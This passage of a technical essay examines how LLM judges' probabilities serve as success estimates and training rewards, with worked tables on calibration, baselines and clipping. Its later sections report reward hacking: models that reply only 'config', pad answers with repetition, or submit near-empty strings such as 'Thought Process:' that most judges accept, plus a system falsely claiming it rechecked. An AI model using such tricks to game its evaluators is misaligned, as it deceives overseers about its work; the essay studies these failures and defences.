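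Sometimes the record given to the model doesn't contain the evidence it needs. In Mohammadi's experiment, 200 of the 300 faults left the agent's final reply unchanged. A Qwen model that saw only the request and the reply called these runs faulty exactly as often as it did the correct runs they came from. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it caught all 200 faults and raised no false alarms on the 100 correct runs. Its overall calibration error was 0.033.

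All these studies used verdicts or stated confidence, so they don't settle whether token probabilities would be better for judging agents.

### What labelled outcomes can repair

An engineer who has labelled some outcomes can adjust the readout to fit them. Platt scaling rescales the log-odds and adds a constant, much as RoboJev's temperature and bias terms do. Isotonic regression can fit any curve that never falls as the readout rises. For the 100 invented films, it would replace readouts near 0.95 with about 0.70.

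Kaddour and colleagues report that Platt scaling reduced the calibration error of GPT's ordinary reviews from 0.42 to 0.01. But the reviews' ROC-AUC was only 0.58, so the corrected probabilities must mostly stay close to the 35% success rate. They would give a well-calibrated estimate of the risk in accepting a solution, but little help in deciding which solutions to accept.

If the engineer needs only the robot's overall success rate, there are simpler corrections. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures. If the robot succeeds 10% of the time, the judge will accept 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.90, or 18% of attempts, nearly twice the true rate. An engineer who knows both acceptance rates can work backwards:

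success rate = (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.10

*PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) corrects an average readout in a similar way. In its simplest form, the method takes the judge's average on many unlabelled cases and adds the difference between the true success rate and the judge's average on a few labelled ones. If a judge averages 0.70 on 10,000 unlabelled films and 0.72 on 100 randomly chosen labelled films, 60 of which show successes, the corrected success rate is 0.70 + (0.60 − 0.72), or 0.58.

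The method was tested on estimating the share of search results that were relevant, with Claude 3 models as judges. The judges' own estimates were biased even after isotonic regression. With 30 labelled searches alone, the standard error was 4.45 percentage points. Adding 3,000 unlabelled searches reduced it to 3.67. The correction applies only to the average, so an engineer deciding whether to accept a single attempt still depends on how well the judge ranks attempts.

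## What changes when the readout becomes a training reward

So far the engineer has asked which number best indicates whether the goal was achieved in existing films and logs. In reinforcement learning, the engineer uses that number as the system's reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more common. The system's behaviour then affects which records the judge sees, and training will produce more of any kind that the judge wrongly scores highly.

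Suppose a judge accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures, and a robot succeeds half the time. The average reward is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.50. After training, the robot succeeds 40% of the time, but its failures look enough like successes that the judge accepts 60% of them. The average reward is now 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.72. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses this pattern of rising reward and falling performance as the signature of reward hacking.

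How soon reward hacking appears depends on the judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), when models were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, their rewards rose sharply, but their scores from a panel of stronger judges rose much less and then levelled off. On a separate medical test, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the reward and the panel's score rose together, and the model was still improving on the medical test when training ended.

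### What each reward pays for

The readouts also differ in how much they pay for the same improvement.

| Change in the posterior | Change in probability | Change in log-probability | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.70 |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 2.31 |

For a small increase in the posterior p, the log-probability rises 1/p times as much as the probability does, and the log-odds rise 1 / [p(1 − p)] times as much. A log-probability reward therefore increases most when hopeless attempts improve and very little when good ones do. The log-odds equal log p − log(1 − p), and −log(1 − p) grows without limit as the remaining doubt, 1 − p, shrinks. Cutting that doubt from 1% to 0.1% raises the log-odds reward by about 2.3, and so does cutting it from 0.1% to 0.01%.

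These differences can change which behaviour earns the most. Here are four invented robots and their average rewards.

| Robot | Posteriors after its attempts | Probability | Log-probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Always 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.11 | 2.20 |
| Erratic | 0.95 nine times in ten, otherwise 0.001 | 0.86 | −0.74 | 1.96 |
| Showy | 0.9999 six times in ten, otherwise 0.10 | 0.64 | −0.92 | 4.65 |
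| Mediocre | Always 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.51 | 0.41 |

If the judge is calibrated, a robot's average probability is its success rate, so rewarding the probability ranks the robots by how often they succeed. Rewarding the log-probability ranks the mediocre robot above the erratic one, because the erratic robot's occasional hopeless attempts incur large penalties. Rewarding the log-odds ranks the showy robot first, although it fails more than a third of the time, because the judge gives its successes probabilities close to 1.

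That is a good argument for using the probability as the reward, but a system also has to be able to learn from its reward. Kwiatkowski and colleagues' models learned nothing from the probability on long proofs. An engineer might start with the log-probability and switch to the probability once the system succeeds fairly often.

### Subtracting a baseline

For a fixed goal and baseline, the difference measure is the probability minus a constant, PMI is the log-probability minus a constant, and the log likelihood ratio is the log-odds minus a constant. Subtracting a constant lowers every behaviour's average reward by the same amount, so the best behaviour stays the best. If an engineer training a robot on one goal replaces the log-probability with PMI, the robot should still do the same thing.

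The baseline does matter when the robot can choose among goals. In the earlier example, the lamp film had a posterior of 0.99 and a PMI of 0.10, while the film of the apple peeled in one strip had a posterior of 0.20 and a PMI of 3.00. A robot that could reliably produce films like these would choose the lamp if rewarded with the log-probability and the apple if rewarded with PMI.

Clipping the reward, which means replacing values beyond a limit with the limit itself, can also change which behaviour it encourages. Suppose a robot's reward each minute is the change in the posterior, whether positive or negative. Putting a cup on a shelf, taking it off and putting it back then gives no more total reward than putting it there once. If the engineer clips the negative rewards to zero, the robot gets more reward each time it repeats the cycle.

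### RLPR: a baseline and a clip

RLPR, Yu and colleagues' method for training models to reason without a checker, uses the reward r − r′, clipped to lie between 0 and 1. Here r is the mean token probability of the reference answer after the model's reasoning, and r′ is the same score without any reasoning. Because the reward subtracts probabilities and not logarithms, it resembles the difference measure more than PMI. Clipping changes the reward only when r − r′ is negative, since the difference cannot exceed 1.

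The model writes eight responses to each prompt. GRPO, a common training algorithm, makes a response more probable if its reward is above the average for its prompt. Here are three invented responses to a prompt with an r′ of 0.60.

| r | Compared with the average, no baseline | r − r′, clipped | Compared with the average, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | +0.30 | 0.20 | +0.13 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | −0.07 |
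| 0.20 | −0.30 | 0 | −0.07 |

Subtracting 0.60 without clipping would not change the second column. With clipping, the second and third responses both earn zero, because their reasoning made the reference answer less probable than it was with no reasoning. If all eight responses fall below the baseline, they all earn zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Yu and colleagues also drop prompts whose rewards vary too little, using a threshold that follows the average variation during training. They removed one part of the method at a time, and the table gives the resulting scores on TheoremQA, a set of science problems that require theorems, and Minerva, a mathematics test.

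| Version | TheoremQA | Minerva |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 41.4 | 37.6 |
| Full method | 55.4 | 56.5 |
| Without the baseline | 52.7 | 54.1 |
| Without dropping prompts | 52.5 | 55.1 |
| Product of token probabilities instead of the mean | 33.5 | 34.2 |

The baseline added 2.7 and 2.4 points. If training compared responses only within a prompt, those gains must have come from the clip or from chance. Chance is a real possibility, because TheoremQA had 747 questions and a score near 55% therefore has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The choice between the mean and the product mattered far more, since training with the product left the model worse than before. A single improbable token can sharply lower the product, and long answers are more likely to contain one. VeriFree, a rival method that uses the product, avoids this problem by discarding reference answers longer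 than seven tokens.

They also checked the reward against people's judgements of eight responses to each of 100 prompts. On general questions, a rule-based checker had a ROC-AUC of 0.61 and a trained verifier model 0.69. The mean token probability did better, even when the model computing it had only half a billion parameters. But those responses came from a model that had not trained on this reward, so the comparison is weak evidence of what happens when a model is trained to raise it. The benchmark scores are better evidence, because other methods marked the answers. The scores may have held up partly because the system could change only the reasoning, while the words being scored came from the training data.

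### When the system writes the words being scored

A system that writes those words itself has an easier way to raise their probability. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) trained models on requests with added constraints that a program can check, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. The program does not check whether the response answers the request. After training on the program's results alone, a model asked to explain some code without repeating any word more than five times replied only "config".

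By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a response given the request and the constraint is proportional to two factors multiplied together: the probability that the response meets the constraint, and the probability of the response given the request alone. The program covers only the first. Yoon and colleagues therefore tried adding the second as a bonus, paid only if the response met at least one constraint:

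bonus = 0.1 × exp(average log-probability per token)

A frozen copy of the original model supplies the log-probabilities. The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B. GPT-5.6 Sol rated response quality from 1 to 10.

| Reward | Constraints met | Quality | Average log-probability | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Program only | 41.4% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
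| Program and direct bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| Program and limited bonus (CALIF) | 28.8% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

The direct bonus raised the log-probability from −1.50 to −0.68, equivalent to a typical token probability rising from 0.22 to 0.51. But quality fell by half, to below the level reached with the program alone. The model had learnt to repeat itself. The share of two-token sequences in its responses that were distinct fell from 71% before training to 18% afterwards.

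Repetition raises the bonus because the bonus is based on the average log-probability per token. Suppose a 100-token response has a total log-probability of −150, or −1.50 per token. If the model then adds 300 tokens of a repeated phrase, each predictable enough to have a log-probability of −0.05, the total falls to −165 but the average rises to −0.41. A bonus based on the total would not reward this padding, but it would reward very short responses.

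A PMI baseline might help here, because it would no longer be constant. Once a phrase has appeared several times, it is predictable with or without the request, so another repetition would add almost nothing to a summed PMI. But the system could then raise its score by echoing unusual words from the request, which is the problem of shared words again. Yoon and colleagues did not test this.

Their own solution, CALIF, rewards log-probability only within a range. Before training, the model answers each request once with the constraints and once without them, and the log-probabilities of these two answers usually become the lower and upper limits. A response between the limits earns the program's reward plus 0.1, provided it met at least one constraint. A response below the lower limit earns only the program's reward, and one above the upper limit earns nothing. For example, with limits of −2.0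 and −1.0, a response that met every constraint would earn 1 at −3.0, 1.1 at −1.5 and 0 at −0.5.

Quality fell to 2.16 without the lower limit and to 3.51 without the upper one. Across five model settings, CALIF raised the share of constraints met from 27.0% to 34.6% and kept quality about the same (4.51 before training, 4.59 after). Training on the program alone raised the share to 44.9%, but quality fell to 2.96. These quality ratings also came from a language model, but not one whose ratings were used to train the systems.

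### Near-empty answers that win a "yes"

A model can still learn to exploit a judge that is asked a question. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which a large Qwen model compared each response with a reference answer and replied "YES" or "NO". The responses soon shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 further questions, 94% of the trained model's responses consisted only of "Thought Process:", and the judge accepted about 90% of such responses.

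They then tried ten near-empty responses on a range of judges. They prompted the general-purpose judges to answer "NO" if a solution was unclear or incomplete. The table gives the percentage of questions on which a judge accepted the response. AIME is a set of competition mathematics problems.

| Judge and dataset | A blank space | "Thought process:" | "Solution" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, GSM8K | 89.0 | 90.9 | 90.5 |
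| Qwen2.5-72B, AIME | 17.9 | 82.3 | 90.9 |
| General-Verifier, AIME | 50.5 | 87.0 | 0.1 |
| Llama3-70B, AIME | 95.1 | 91.1 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4o, GSM8K | 35.9 | 21.1 | 40.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, MATH | 57.7 | 23.8 | 32.2 |

A blank response resembles the "N/A" input of contextual calibration, so an engineer could use the probability of "yes" after a blank response as a baseline. Suppose this baseline is 0.90, and an honest attempt at the question is correct 40% of the time.

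| Response | Probability of "yes" | Minus the baseline | Minus the baseline, clipped at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thought process:" | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Correct answer | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Wrong answer | 0.05 | −0.85 | 0 |
| Honest attempt, on average | 0.43 | −0.47 | 0.036 |

The empty response scores 0.48 higher than the honest attempt with or without the baseline, as the argument about constants implies. With the clip, the honest attempt scores higher, because the low probability the judge assigns to wrong answers no longer reduces the reward for trying, and the empty response receives almost no reward.

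This works only if the judge accepts blank responses about as readily as other empty ones. The published figures are acceptance rates, not probabilities of "yes", but they suggest that this condition often would not hold. On AIME, Qwen2.5-72B accepted a blank space 17.9% of the time and "Thought process:" 82.3% of the time. If the probabilities were similar, "Thought process:" would earn a clipped reward of about 0.64, while the honest attempt would average about 0.32. Taking the highest score among several empty responses would be a safer baseline, but training could find one that isn't on the list. Zhao and colleagues found new ones just by searching for similar phrases, including "Let's do this step by step.", which GPT-4o accepted on half the GSM8K questions.

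Large judges may be solving the question themselves and then comparing the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response. If so, "yes" means that the reference answer is right, and adjusting its probability won't make it a judgement of the response. The results of removing the question from the prompt support this explanation. Averaged over the ten responses, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to 0% on GSM8K, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on NaturalReasoning, whose questions are more open-ended. Asking the judge to reason and taking a majority of five verdicts helped on some datasets but raised the GSM8K rate to 95.5%.

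Training the judge worked best. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments "NO" and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. A seven-billion-parameter judge trained on this data accepted the ten responses 0.1% of the time on average and matched GPT-4o's level of agreement with people. They did not use the judge to train another system, which would have been a harder test because that system could have found different weaknesses.

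### The agent that never stops checking

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a problem that would remain even if the judge were perfect. As the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 12* summarises it, an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips will never find it best to stop, because even after it seems to have made them, it can always gain by becoming more certain that there are ten. Its posterior probability of success never reaches 1, so it might keep acquiring resources for further checks.

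Whether the agent gains from being more certain depends on its reward. Suppose its posterior that the goal was achieved is 0.99, and it can run a check that is right 95% of the time. A good result (probability 0.941) raises the posterior to 0.9995, and a bad result lowers it to 0.84. The table shows how much the check changes the expected reward, first if the agent can only look, and then if it can redo the job after a bad result, which returns the posterior to 0.99. The last column uses a reward of 1 whenever the posterior is above 0.95.

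| | Probability | Log-probability | Log-odds | Threshold of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look only | 0 | −0.0008 | 2.60 | −0.059 |
| Look, and redo the job if necessary | 0.0089 | 0.0090 | 2.77 | 0 |

If an agent's reward is the probability it assigns to having achieved its goal, checking alone doesn't raise its expected reward, because a coherent agent's average posterior after a check equals its prior. Bostrom's agent therefore has a reason to check only if it can correct a mistake, such as by making another paperclip. All future checks together can add at most 0.01 to its reward. If each check subtracts 0.001, the first is worth making, but a good result leaves only 0.0005 of doubt, so the second is not. If checks subtract nothing, the agent still has no reason to stop.

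Using the log-odds as the reward makes the problem much worse. The agent gains 2.60 from looking even if it can do nothing about the result, and after a good result the next check is worth 2.65. It would keep checking as long as the results stayed good and the penalty for each check was below that. Subtracting a baseline changes none of these figures, so the log likelihood ratio creates the same incentive as the log-odds, PMI the same as the log-probability, and the difference measure the same as the probability. Above the prior, Z multiplies gains in probability by 1 / (1 − prior), so checks are worth ten times as much for a job with a prior of 0.90.

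A threshold removes the incentive to become more certain, but it gives the agent a reason to avoid evidence that the goal wasn't achieved. An agent at 0.99 already has its full reward, so a check could only take it away. Rewarding the log-probability creates a mild version of the same incentive. An engineer who uses a threshold should therefore have someone other than the agent make the checks.

*Superintelligence 12* mentions other ways to limit the agent, including risk-averse preferences, short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil. In the discussion below, one reader suggests letting the agent settle for 89% to 95% certainty, but adds that Bostrom considered similar proposals and thought such an agent would still be extremely difficult to constrain.

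These calculations assume that the agent's reward depends on its own coherent posterior. If an outside judge determines the reward instead, a system might get it with less work by writing "I checked again and everything is correct" than by checking. A coherent judge would give that line little weight if the system would also write it after a failure. But confident closing messages did sway the judges in Advani's study.
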